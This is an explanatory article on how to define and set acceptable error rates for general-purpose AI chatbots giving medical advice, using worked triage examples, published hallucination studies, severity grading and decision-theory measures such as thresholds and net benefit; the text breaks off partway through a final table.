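# What error rate is acceptable when general-purpose AI models give medical advice

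## Why a single error rate does not answer the question

A general-purpose AI model is a conversational model that a company sells for any use and that no regulator has authorised as a medical device. People still ask products built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, about their symptoms, prescriptions and test results, and some of the answers are wrong. An acceptable error rate is the share of wrong answers that a regulator, a health service or the maker is willing to tolerate for the sake of the right ones. Medicine has long judged imperfect diagnostic tests, and most of its methods also apply to chatbots, but they rarely produce a single number.

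### Who asks, and about what

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's January report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), put health at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, or billions of messages a week. In the United States, about seven in ten of these conversations took place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, when a person with a worrying symptom has few options besides an emergency department.

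These are a company's counts of its own traffic, but independent surveys in the United States also find heavy use. In March 2026, KFF's *Poll* (2026) found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% ever use one for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults had used a chatbot to look for the cause of their symptoms, 22% to ask about treatments, 20% to get help with lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Among people who use chatbots at all, half ask about the cause of symptoms (Pew Research Center, 2026).

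Not all of these people have a doctor to check the answer with. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* summarises a survey from the last quarter of 2025, in which 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past month said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 27% said they did not want to. Others ask for a parent or a child, and so describe symptoms they do not feel themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare in October 2026.

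Actual conversations cover a similar range of subjects. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. Requests for general information were the most common kind in every country, at 28% to 49%. Questions about symptoms and about caring for a known condition made up roughly another third, and much of the remainder concerned fitness or emotional wellbeing. An error rate taken over the whole collection would count a wrong answer about protein intake the same as a wrong answer about chest pain.

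### Chatbots, health products and medical devices

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as a dedicated experience that combines the chatbot with the user's own health information. It is a consumer health product, meaning that a company has added health features to a general-purpose model and sells the result to the public. OpenAI first released it to a limited group, and in July began opening a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, to adults in the United States. These users can let the chatbot draw on their medical records and Apple Health data. OpenAI describes the purpose as "supporting, not replacing" professional care.

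That wording matters legally because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, meaning the medical purpose and users that its maker declares. Regulators authorise a device for a declared purpose, such as detecting one disease in one group of patients, and the maker must supply evidence for that purpose. A chatbot that answers any question has no such limit on its purpose. OpenAI told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, that if the agency kept evaluating devices disease by disease, it might ask for performance data on every potential disease, which the company considers neither feasible nor necessary. It is hard to dispute that collecting all those data is infeasible, but whether they are necessary depends on what the chatbot's answers lead people to do.

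Users pay little attention to the boundary between the health product and the ordinary chatbot. Among people with early access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, according to OpenAI, so an error limit that applied only inside it would have missed most of them. Commentators also confuse the two. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the New York hospital system, gives ChatGPT Health about 40 million daily users, but OpenAI had published that figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

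### Two systems and 100,000 conversations

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. It is the easiest kind of medical advice to score, because the advice can be compared with what the person turned out to have. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care. Real triage has several levels, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

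Suppose that 100,000 people each describe a new symptom to a chatbot, and 1,000 of them have an emergency. The prevalence of emergencies, meaning their share of all conversations, is then 1%. This prevalence and the two systems compared here are invented. A two-by-two table sorts each system's answers by whether the person had an emergency and what the system advised.

| Advice | System A: emergency | System A: no emergency | System B: emergency | System B: no emergency |
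|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek urgent care | 950 | 19,800 | 800 | 4,950 |
| Less urgent care | 50 | 79,200 | 200 | 94,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition, here an emergency, whom the system correctly identifies. System A identifies 950 of 1,000, a sensitivity of 95%, and System B identifies 800, or 80%. Their miss rates are therefore 5% and 20%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly identifies as not having it. System B does better on this measure, with 95% (94,050 of 99,000) compared with 80% for System A (79,200 of 99,000).

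System A misses 50 emergencies and sends 19,800 people to urgent care needlessly, which makes 19,850 mistakes and an overall error rate of 19.85%. System B misses 200 emergencies and sends 4,950 people needlessly, which makes 5,150 mistakes and an error rate of 5.15%. System B's overall error rate is about a quarter of System A's, even though it misses four times as many emergencies.

The reason is visible in the formula:

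overall error rate = prevalence × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

At a prevalence of 1%, the overall error rate gives the miss rate a weight of 1% and the rate of needless referrals a weight of 99%. If System B caught all 200 emergencies it now misses, with no more needless referrals, its overall error rate would fall only from 5.15% to 4.95%. Raising its specificity from 95% to 96% would reduce the error rate more, even though the system would still miss all 200 emergencies.

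In the extreme case, a program that told all 100,000 people to rest at home would be wrong only about the 1,000 emergencies. Its error rate would be 1%, far lower than either system's, but its sensitivity would be zero. A company whose only commitment was to lower its overall error rate would have a reason to move in that direction. It might do so without noticing, because a small change in how readily a model recommends urgent care can reduce false alarms while increasing missed emergencies, or the reverse.

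System A is not necessarily the better choice. It sends 14,850 more people to urgent care needlessly than System B does, and those visits cost money, take up staff time and expose some patients to unnecessary tests. Choosing between the systems requires a judgement, which the table does not provide, about how many needless visits are as bad as one missed emergency.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases, even if neither system changes. If 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations were emergencies, System A's error rate would be 18.5% and System B's 6.5%. If half were emergencies, both rates would be 12.5%, and with a larger share than that, System A's would be lower. Two laboratories could therefore test the same two systems correctly and rank them in opposite orders because their tests included different shares of emergencies.

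### What the answer is worth to the person who gets it

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for people who have an emergency and people who do not, but someone asking for advice does not know which group they are in. Someone told to go to the emergency department wants to know how likely the advice is to be right, which is what predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of people advised to seek urgent care who have an emergency, and the negative predictive value is the share of people given less urgent advice who do not.

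System A advises 20,750 people to seek urgent care, and 950 of them have an emergency, so its positive predictive value is 4.6%. For System B the figure is 800 of 5,750, or 13.9%. System A therefore sends about 22 people to urgent care for every emergency it finds, and System B about 7. Both predictive values are low, despite sensitivities of 95% and 80%, because emergencies are rare. When 99 people in 100 have nothing urgent, even a modest rate of false alarms among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

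False alarms at this rate also do harm that the table does not include. A person who has twice gone to hospital on a chatbot's advice and been sent home may not go a third time. If many users learn to discount the warnings, the sensitivity measured in a laboratory will overstate the protection they get.

Both systems have high negative predictive values. System A gives less urgent advice to 79,250 people, and that advice is right for 79,200 of them, or 99.94%. System B's less urgent advice is right for 94,050 of 94,250 people, or 99.79%. A maker could truthfully advertise either system as more than 99.7% reliable when it tells people that they do not need urgent care.

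A high negative predictive value is easy to reach when emergencies are rare. A program that told everybody to rest at home would reach 99%, because 99% of the people had no emergency to begin with. A sound way to interpret the figure is to convert it into the risk that remains after reassurance and compare that with the starting risk. The chance of an emergency is 1 in 100 at the start, about 1 in 470 after reassurance from System B, and about 1 in 1,600 after reassurance from System A. Reassurance from either system is therefore informative, but the risk remaining after System A's is less than a third of the risk remaining after System B's. This difference is hard to see when the two negative predictive values are given as percentages.

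Predictive values depend on the population as well as the system. If one conversation in ten were an emergency, System A's positive predictive value would rise to 34.5% and System B's to 64%. System B's negative predictive value would drop to 97.7%, so about 1 in 44 of the people it reassured would have an emergency. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of users changes, which may not hold in practice. A chatbot used mainly at night by people with severe pain needs its own figures rather than those from a daytime trial with milder complaints.

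### Single figures in published reports

Published figures have the same gaps. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that the rate of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the starting rate. If the rate started at 10%, a 71% fall would leave 29 million responses with a flagged problem per billion. If it started at 0.1%, the same fall would leave 290,000. The post also does not break the problems down by severity, so a wrong date for a vaccine's approval could count the same as a wrong dose. The figure is evidence of improvement on whatever OpenAI's monitors flag, but it cannot show whether the remaining errors are few enough or mild enough to accept.

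An error rate measured only on emergencies leaves out over-triage. Researchers at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in a structured test. This is a miss rate, and a reader also needs the over-triage rate before comparing it with anything else.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show that one set of conversations can yield widely different rates. They used Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to score the safety of ChatGPT's responses from 1 to 7. They gave each conversation the score of its worst response and counted 3 or below as high-risk. Between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions, and 8% to 12% for general health information. Between 52% and 62% of users had received at least one high-risk response. When the researchers also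 gave Gemini what users had revealed about themselves in earlier conversations, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

No clinician graded these answers, and the researchers chose the cutoff of 3 themselves, so the error rates should be treated with caution. The difference between kinds of question is more reliable because one AI judge scored all the answers on the same scale, though it may have been stricter about questions that involve symptoms. Even so, an error rate of "about one in five" isn't accurate for either someone asking what a vitamin does or someone asking about chest pain.

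Anyone who sets a limit therefore has to decide first what counts as an error and which errors are severe. They then have to decide how many needless visits to accept for each emergency caught, and whether to compare the chatbot with a doctor, a telephone nurse, a web search or no advice at all. They can check the resulting limit against those that regulators have already accepted for home tests and diagnostic software. It is worth choosing test cases, deciding how many to use and finding people to mark the answers only after these steps. They then have to estimate from the measured rates how many patients would be harmed, and somebody has to keep measuring after release because the model and its users will change.

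## Defining the error: what published hallucination figures count

A hallucination is a statement that a model makes without support from its source or from the medical evidence. Published rates for medical summaries alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The rates vary partly because some models hallucinate more than others and partly because researchers count different things, so the same set of answers can produce very different rates.

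Published results vary widely. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote when summarising medical consultations. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI models behind chatbots.) Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, judged 21.6% to 43.2% of chatbot answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% unsafe. Penn State's press release *Calling Doctor GPT* gives an accuracy of about 76%. In an audit for the journal BMJ Open, half of the answers were problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

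| Study | Models | Questions | Unit counted | Who marked | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 25 primary care consultations, each summarised in 18 experiments | Sentence in the summary | Two doctors, with a senior clinician to settle disagreements | Content that the transcript does not support |
| Draelos and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.0 and 3.1, late 2024 | 222 requests for advice, drawn from common web searches | Answer | One physician per question | Problematic: below the standard of a board-certified physician. Unsafe: could harm someone who acted on it |
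| Penn State | ChatGPT-3.5 and 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B | 212 prompts from 34 students and staff | Answer | Nine physicians | Inaccurate information |
| BMJ Group on the BMJ Open audit | Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, February 2025 | 50 per chatbot, written to strain it | Answer | Two experts per subject | Could lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm |

Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the rates themselves are history. The definitions still matter, because newer studies use similar ones.

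### What the four studies counted

The 1.47% in the first study is not an estimate of how often a chatbot gives patients wrong advice, because GPT-4's task was to summarise consultations. It had the full transcript of each one, and doctors could check every sentence of its note against that text. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain supplies a few lines, and no transcript contains the right answer.

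The doctors also looked for omissions, meaning clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that GPT-4 left out of the note. They found 1,712 among 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. This can't be added to the 1.47%, which is a share of the sentences in the notes, not the transcripts. The two kinds of error can be compared per note. On average, each of the 450 notes contained 0.4 hallucinated sentences and left out 3.8 relevant ones.

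Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. Counting only hallucinations would have missed 77% of the major errors.

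In advice to patients, an error of commission is advice that is wrong or inappropriate, and an error of omission leaves out advice that the patient needed. Omissions are harder to find in advice than in a summary, because there is no transcript to compare it with. Draelos and colleagues relied on each physician's knowledge of what a competent colleague would have written. The fault they recorded most often was failing to ask about the patient's history. When a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o advised watching the child and calling the pediatrician, but did not check that the object was a penny. A button battery would need emergency removal. Every sentence of such an answer can be true, so a search for hallucinations would miss the omission.

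Their "unsafe" category includes any answer containing anything that could harm someone who acted on it, however slightly. They left out general questions, such as whether a disease has warning signs, because advice can do more harm. They also entered each question as a single line, with no follow-up. The 5% to 13% therefore describes first answers to short requests for advice. The rate would probably have been lower across all health questions, judging by the gap Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found between questions about symptoms and requests for general information.

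It is a coincidence that the Penn State inaccuracy rate of 23.8% (from an accuracy of 76.2%) is close to the 21.6% of Claude's answers that were problematic. The Penn State researchers collected their prompts through a competition in which people submitted exchanges about real or imaginary complaints, written as a patient or as a doctor. Eight prizes went to the most accurate answers and one to the answer most likely to cause harm. Most contestants therefore had a reason to look for good answers and a few had a reason to look for bad ones, so it is hard to say what the resulting rate estimates.

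In the BMJ Open audit, by contrast, the direction of error is clear. The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded the prompts to push chatbots towards it. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that they acknowledge this may have overstated how often answers are problematic. Of the 49 answers experts judged highly problematic, 40 were replies to open-ended questions. The result is useful as a stress test of how chatbots fail under pressure, but it cannot show how often ordinary users get bad advice.

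*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) uses 131 prompts selected because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated on them every time. The 100% hallucination rate on these prompts is therefore a result of how they were selected. The paper treats medical hallucination as an umbrella term covering seven categories, including outdated facts, invented references and unsafe recommendations.

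Some researchers count only one of these categories, fabricated references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the number of fabricated references divided by the total number of references. This rate, which ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2, does not measure whether the advice about rosacea was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, and a model that never cited anything could not hallucinate by this definition.

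### From wrong statements to wrong answers

Suppose that 1.5% of a model's statements are wrong and that a typical answer contains 20 statements. If the statements are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.985 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 74%. The other 26% of answers contain at least one error. The general formula is:

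share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of statements that are wrong and n is the number of statements in an answer. A conversation with five such answers has 100 statements, and 78% of these conversations would contain an error. A company could thus describe the same model with 1.5%, 26% or 78%, depending on the unit.

Real errors are not independent. They cluster because a model that misreads a question will often build several further statements on the mistake, and because some questions are harder than others. In 1,000 answers with 20,000 statements, 300 statements would be wrong. If no answer contained more than one of them, 300 answers (30%) would have an error. If every statement in the affected answers were wrong, only 15 answers (1.5%) would have an error. The 26% expected from independent errors is close to the top of this range, so clustering nearly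 always makes the true share lower.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, nine questions in ten are easy, with 0.5% of statements wrong, and one in ten is hard, with 10.5% wrong. The average is still 1.5%, and about 17.5% of answers contain an error. That is lower than 26% overall, but people with hard questions get a faulty answer 89% of the time.

The GPT-4 summaries show this kind of clustering. One of the 18 experiments, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences in 25 of the 450 notes. Applying the average rate to that version of the software would have badly underestimated its errors.

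*Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured errors both per answer and per conversation. The researchers had models play a patient preparing for a colonoscopy and a coach who answered from a hospital's written instructions. Medically trained raters marked 50 conversations for each of four models in 2025. OpenAI's o3 gave 15 wrong answers out of 231, or 6.5%, and these fell in 12 of its 50 conversations, or 24%. If the errors had been independent, about 27% of conversations would have contained at least one, so the errors were slightly clustered.

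A larger comparison, marked by an AI model, gave a more striking result. When o3 answered questions it had written itself, 9.3% of answers were wrong and 36.8% of conversations contained an error. When it answered questions written by Meta's Llama 3.3, a similar 7.6% of answers were wrong, but only 7.2% of conversations contained an error, because all 93 wrong answers fell in 18 of the 250 conversations. The exact 7.2% figure is unreliable, since the AI marker also found heavy clustering in another model's conversations where human raters had found little. Still, similar error rates per answer can go with very different rates per conversation.

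Reports sometimes accidentally change the unit being counted. In June, OpenAI announced a 71% fall in responses with at least one flagged factual problem. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* described this as a fall in the rate of incorrect health statements. If each answer contains 20 statements, the error rate per answer can be anywhere from one to 20 times the rate per statement.

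### Grading errors by severity

Severity grading sorts errors by the harm that could plausibly follow if someone acted on them. Asgari and colleagues took their five-level scale from the certification of medical devices. The level depends on how bad the injury is and how many patients it affects. A small injury to one patient who soon recovers is "minor", the death of one patient is "major", and the death of several is "catastrophic". In the same paper's headline counts, "major" has a much lower threshold and covers any error that could change a diagnosis or treatment.

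*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) shows how much grading can change a result. In May and June 2026, the researchers put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination if every citation that the researchers' software failed to verify counted as one. In 78 of these, the only fault was a failed database lookup, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 74.2%. Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained something that could alter a treatment decision, such as a detailed account of a nonexistent protocol.

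Most of the remaining hallucinations were citations that nobody could trace. These make an answer harder to check but do not change its advice. They also largely determined how the models ranked on overall hallucination rate, which ranged from 73% to 100%. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, nearly half of them untraceable, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, of which 16% were untraceable. Rates of errors that could alter treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and the test was too small to distinguish any two models reliably.

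Error rates varied more with the question than with the model. Forty-five of the 100 questions contained something invented, such as a fictitious bracket system listed among real ones. Errors that could alter treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to these questions and in 1.8% of answers to the others. The 1.8% is probably too low, because the coding rules allowed an invented protocol to be counted only if the question itself contained an invention. Allaf and Ozcan also used their own judgment to assign kinds of error to levels, assuming the reader was a clinician. The overall hallucination rate was higher than the clinical error rate under all six definitions of a clinical error that they tried, but the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 7.9 depending on the definition.

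In the colonoscopy study, raters judged the harmfulness of each error separately. o3 made 17 errors, the fewest of the four models, and 11 of them (65%) were harmful. Mistral Large made 114, of which 37 (32%) were harmful. A larger share of o3's errors were harmful, but it made fewer than a third as many harmful errors as Mistral Large. GPT-4.1 made 28 errors, more than o3, but the same number were harmful (11). Per answer, the rate of harm was 3.6% for GPT-4.1 and 4.3% for o3, a difference of one answer.

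Advice counted as "harmful" here if it could plausibly lead to poor bowel preparation, a broken rule about fasting or medication, or a cancelled procedure. Many of the errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that the patient needs a driver. A cancelled colonoscopy wastes a day and may delay a diagnosis, but it is much less serious than a patient's death.

Clinicians can also grade the possible answers before any model sees the question. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist do this for 200 multiple-choice questions, which they gave to 34 models. With no reference material, the models chose a wrong option 26.5% of the time on average. They chose a high-risk option, which could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, 12.0% of the time. Only 1.8% of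 answers were "unsafe", meaning they directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. Draelos and colleagues called any answer that could cause harm "unsafe", so their unsafe rates are closer in meaning to the 12.0% high-risk rate.

Higher accuracy did not always reduce high-risk errors. When the models received material from a single search of a radiology website, accuracy averaged 76.0% and high-risk errors 9.6%. A multi-step search raised accuracy to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, to 10.3%. These differences are small and come from a multiple-choice test, whereas an open conversation gives a model many more ways to go wrong.

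Even a simple grading of severity can noticeably change a result. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), reviewers marked 16 of 150 answers (10.7%) about recurrent mouth ulcers as potentially unsafe. Without the five they considered minor, the rate was 7.3%.

### HealthBench and current models

AI companies mostly report health performance by scoring replies against a set of criteria, rather than by counting hallucinations. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for judging a model's reply to each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* puts the total at about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. They cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context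 and whether the model followed instructions. GPT-4.1 grades the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model available to ChatGPT's free users, includes HealthBench in its health section.

The latest models score lower than one might expect on a second test, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% after adjusting for answer length, according to figures compiled by the software company Vellum. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% and 56.6%.

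These scores do not mean that GPT-6 Astra is wrong 36.6% of the time, because a model loses marks on a rubric for unclear explanations as well as dangerous ones. A reply to someone with crushing chest pain that met nine of ten equally weighted criteria would score 90%, but it could kill the patient if the criterion it failed was the one about calling an ambulance. Calculating an error rate from such a test requires knowing which criteria concern severe harm and how often models fail at least one of them.

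Rubrics can catch omissions that a search for hallucinations would miss, because their criteria specify what a good answer must contain. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* lists completeness and appropriate escalation to medical care among the qualities that OpenAI's tests assess, and both concern omissions. Rubrics are weaker at catching errors of commission. Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician had foreseen it for that question, and the ways of giving bad advice are practically unlimited. A marker who reads the whole answer and looks for anything dangerous can catch problems that the rubric's author did not foresee.

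Independent error counts lag behind model releases. ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are among the newest models in the studies above. In the colonoscopy test, the AI marker alone marked 6.9% of GPT-5.1's answers wrong. Later models may well do better, but neither their HealthBench scores nor a lower rate of untraceable citations would show by how much.

### A definition that includes omissions

The most useful measure for setting a limit is the share of conversations of a stated type that contain at least one severe error. An error can be something wrong in the answer or something missing from it, and it is severe if acting on the answer as given could plausibly cause death, lasting injury or a need for urgent treatment.

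The conversation is a better unit for counting errors than the sentence or the single answer because people act on the whole exchange. A conversation with three severe errors counts once. Counting by conversation requires a rule for corrections. If the model gives a dangerous dose in its first answer and withdraws it in the fourth, the error should still count because the person may already have taken the tablets. If the model asks a necessary question first and gives the right advice after the reply, there is no error to count.

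Every answer leaves something out, so there must be a limit on which omissions count as errors. If a model listed every remote danger, few people would read to the end. Draelos and colleagues treated an excessively long answer with its critical advice at the bottom as a fault. To set a workable limit, clinicians could write down, before they see any answers, the few things that the model must tell or ask the person in each case. For a feverish baby under three months old, the list would include the need for emergency care. Failing to ask the child's age would count as a severe error if it led the model to leave that advice out.

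A published error rate has to state the type of conversation it covers. Suppose that missed emergencies are the only severe errors in the invented example of 100,000 conversations about a new symptom. System A's severe error rate is then 0.05% (50 conversations) and System B's is 0.2% (200 conversations). Among the 1,000 conversations that concern an emergency, the rates are 5% and 20%. All four rates are correct, but a company that published its system's rate for all 100,000 conversations without naming the type would make the system look a hundred times safer than the rate for emergencies would. None of these rates includes needless referrals to urgent care, which are rarely severe errors and need a separate rate.

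## Setting a limit from the consequences of each error

Severe errors and needless referrals need separate rates, but anyone choosing between two systems still has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Decision theory provides a way to do this, starting with how likely it must be that a single patient has an illness before treatment is worth its harms.

### The probability at which urgent care is worth advising

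The usual rule comes from two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who developed it in the 1970s and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Suppose that a person has an emergency with probability p. If they do, going to urgent care brings a benefit. If they do not, the visit does some harm, such as a lost evening, a bill or an unnecessary scan. Going is worthwhile on average when

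p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

which rearranges to

p > harm / (harm + benefit)

A model should advise an urgent visit when the probability of an emergency is above a threshold of 1/(1 + H). H is the harm ratio, the number of needless urgent visits that someone judges to be as bad as one missed emergency, and the threshold depends only on this ratio. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

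H should be much higher for advice about emergencies, because a missed heart attack can kill and an unnecessary trip to hospital does less harm than an invasive procedure. At H = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%, so a chatbot should recommend urgent care even to someone with a 2% chance of needing it.

Of the two invented systems, System A has the lower positive predictive value, since only 4.6% of the people it sends to urgent care have an emergency. That is still more than four times the threshold at H = 100, so its advice to seek urgent care is worth following. At H = 10 the threshold would be 9.1%, and System A's advice would not be worth following. System B's advice still would be, because 13.9% of the people it sends to urgent care have an emergency.

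The 1980 paper derives two thresholds for doctors who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between. A chatbot's easiest test is to ask another question. This takes the user a few seconds, so it is worth doing over a wide range of probabilities, but only if some answer could change the advice. If someone's description of chest pain suggests a 20% chance of an emergency, a reassuring answer would have to cut the odds 25-fold to bring the probability below the 0.99% threshold. Few questions can produce such an answer, so the model should tell this person to get help before it asks anything else.

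### Adding up the loss

Applied to many conversations, the harm ratio gives a total:

loss = H × missed emergencies + needless visits

Losses are measured in needless visits, with each missed emergency counting as H visits, and the calculation assumes that everyone follows the advice. At H = 100, System A's 50 missed emergencies count for 5,000 and its needless visits add 19,800, for a loss of 24,800. System B's 200 missed emergencies count for 20,000 and its needless visits add 4,950, for a loss of 24,950. The losses are almost equal, although System B's overall error rate is about a quarter of System A's. System A catches 150 more emergencies but causes 14,850 more needless visits, or 99 for each extra emergency caught, so the two systems tie at H = 99. System A is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is worse than 99 needless visits.

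The answer also depends on how common emergencies are. The table keeps H at 100 and adds two crude policies, one that sends nobody to urgent care and one that sends everybody.

| Emergencies per 100,000 conversations | System A | System B | Send nobody | Send everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 20,480 | 6,995 | 10,000 | 99,900 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 24,800 | 24,950 | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| 5,000 (5%) | 44,000 | 104,750 | 500,000 | 95,000 |

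System B is clearly better when emergencies are very rare, and System A is clearly better when they are fairly common. At a prevalence of 0.1%, System A does more harm than a program that never recommends urgent care. At 5%, System B does more harm than a program that always recommends it. A system that is useful to one group of users can therefore do more harm in another group than giving everyone the same advice, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

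Common measures of accuracy do not show this. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes a model's accuracy from its usefulness and cites the Youden index as a typical measure of accuracy. The index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, equals 0.75 for both systems at every prevalence, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

H must also match the definition of an emergency. Suppose that one missed emergency in five ends in lasting harm, and that people judge such harm to be as bad as 500 needless visits. H is then 100 for each missed emergency, and System A's 50 misses are as bad as 5,000 needless visits. An analyst who counted only the ten misses that end in lasting harm would have to use 500 to get the same total. Using 100 would allow twice for the misses that cause no lasting harm, and make the total look five times less serious.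 *The threshold model revisited* describes a similar mistake, in which the classic threshold counts a disease's outcomes twice because the definition of the disease already includes them.

A moral objection to adding up losses this way is that 100 people's saved evenings can cancel out one stranger's untreated heart attack, whereas Pauker and Kassirer's rule weighs a benefit and a harm to the same patient. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) points out that clinical applications of decision theory had mainly concerned how an individual should choose. It places choices for a group under moral philosophy, welfare economics and political theory.

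One reply is that nobody knows in advance who has the emergency. If all 100,000 people face the same 1% risk and put H at 100, each would choose the system with the lower loss, and the total is just the sum of their individual expected losses. This is convincing as long as the risks are equal. If half the users are young adults with a 0.1% risk and half are older people with a 5% risk, System A leaves the young worse off than no advice would and helps the old a great deal. A low total loss would then hide the fact that the old benefit at the expense of the young. A model can avoid much of this by estimating each person's risk from their age and history and applying the same threshold to everyone.

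### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced a related measure, net benefit, in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w, the odds at the threshold probability, equals 1/H. The first term is the share of all conversations in which the system catches an emergency. The second is the share that end in a needless referral, divided by H. For System A at H = 100, the net benefit is 0.0095 − 0.00198 = 0.00752. The system is therefore worth as much as one that catches 752 emergencies per 100,000 conversations and sends nobody to hospital needlessly. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, a perfect model's net benefit equals the incidence of the outcome, which here is 1,000 per 100,000.

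Net benefit ranks systems in the same order as the loss does, since the loss is H times the amount by which net benefit falls short of 1,000. Unlike traditional measures, net benefit has a natural zero, which is the value of sending nobody to urgent care. A system with a negative net benefit is therefore worse than giving no advice. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One was better at ranking patients by risk, but its predicted risks were somewhat inaccurate, and a doctor could not decide from those two facts whether to use it.

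A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 conversations for a few values of H, at a prevalence of 1%.

| H | Threshold | System A | System B | Send everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | −1,030 | 305 | −8,900 |
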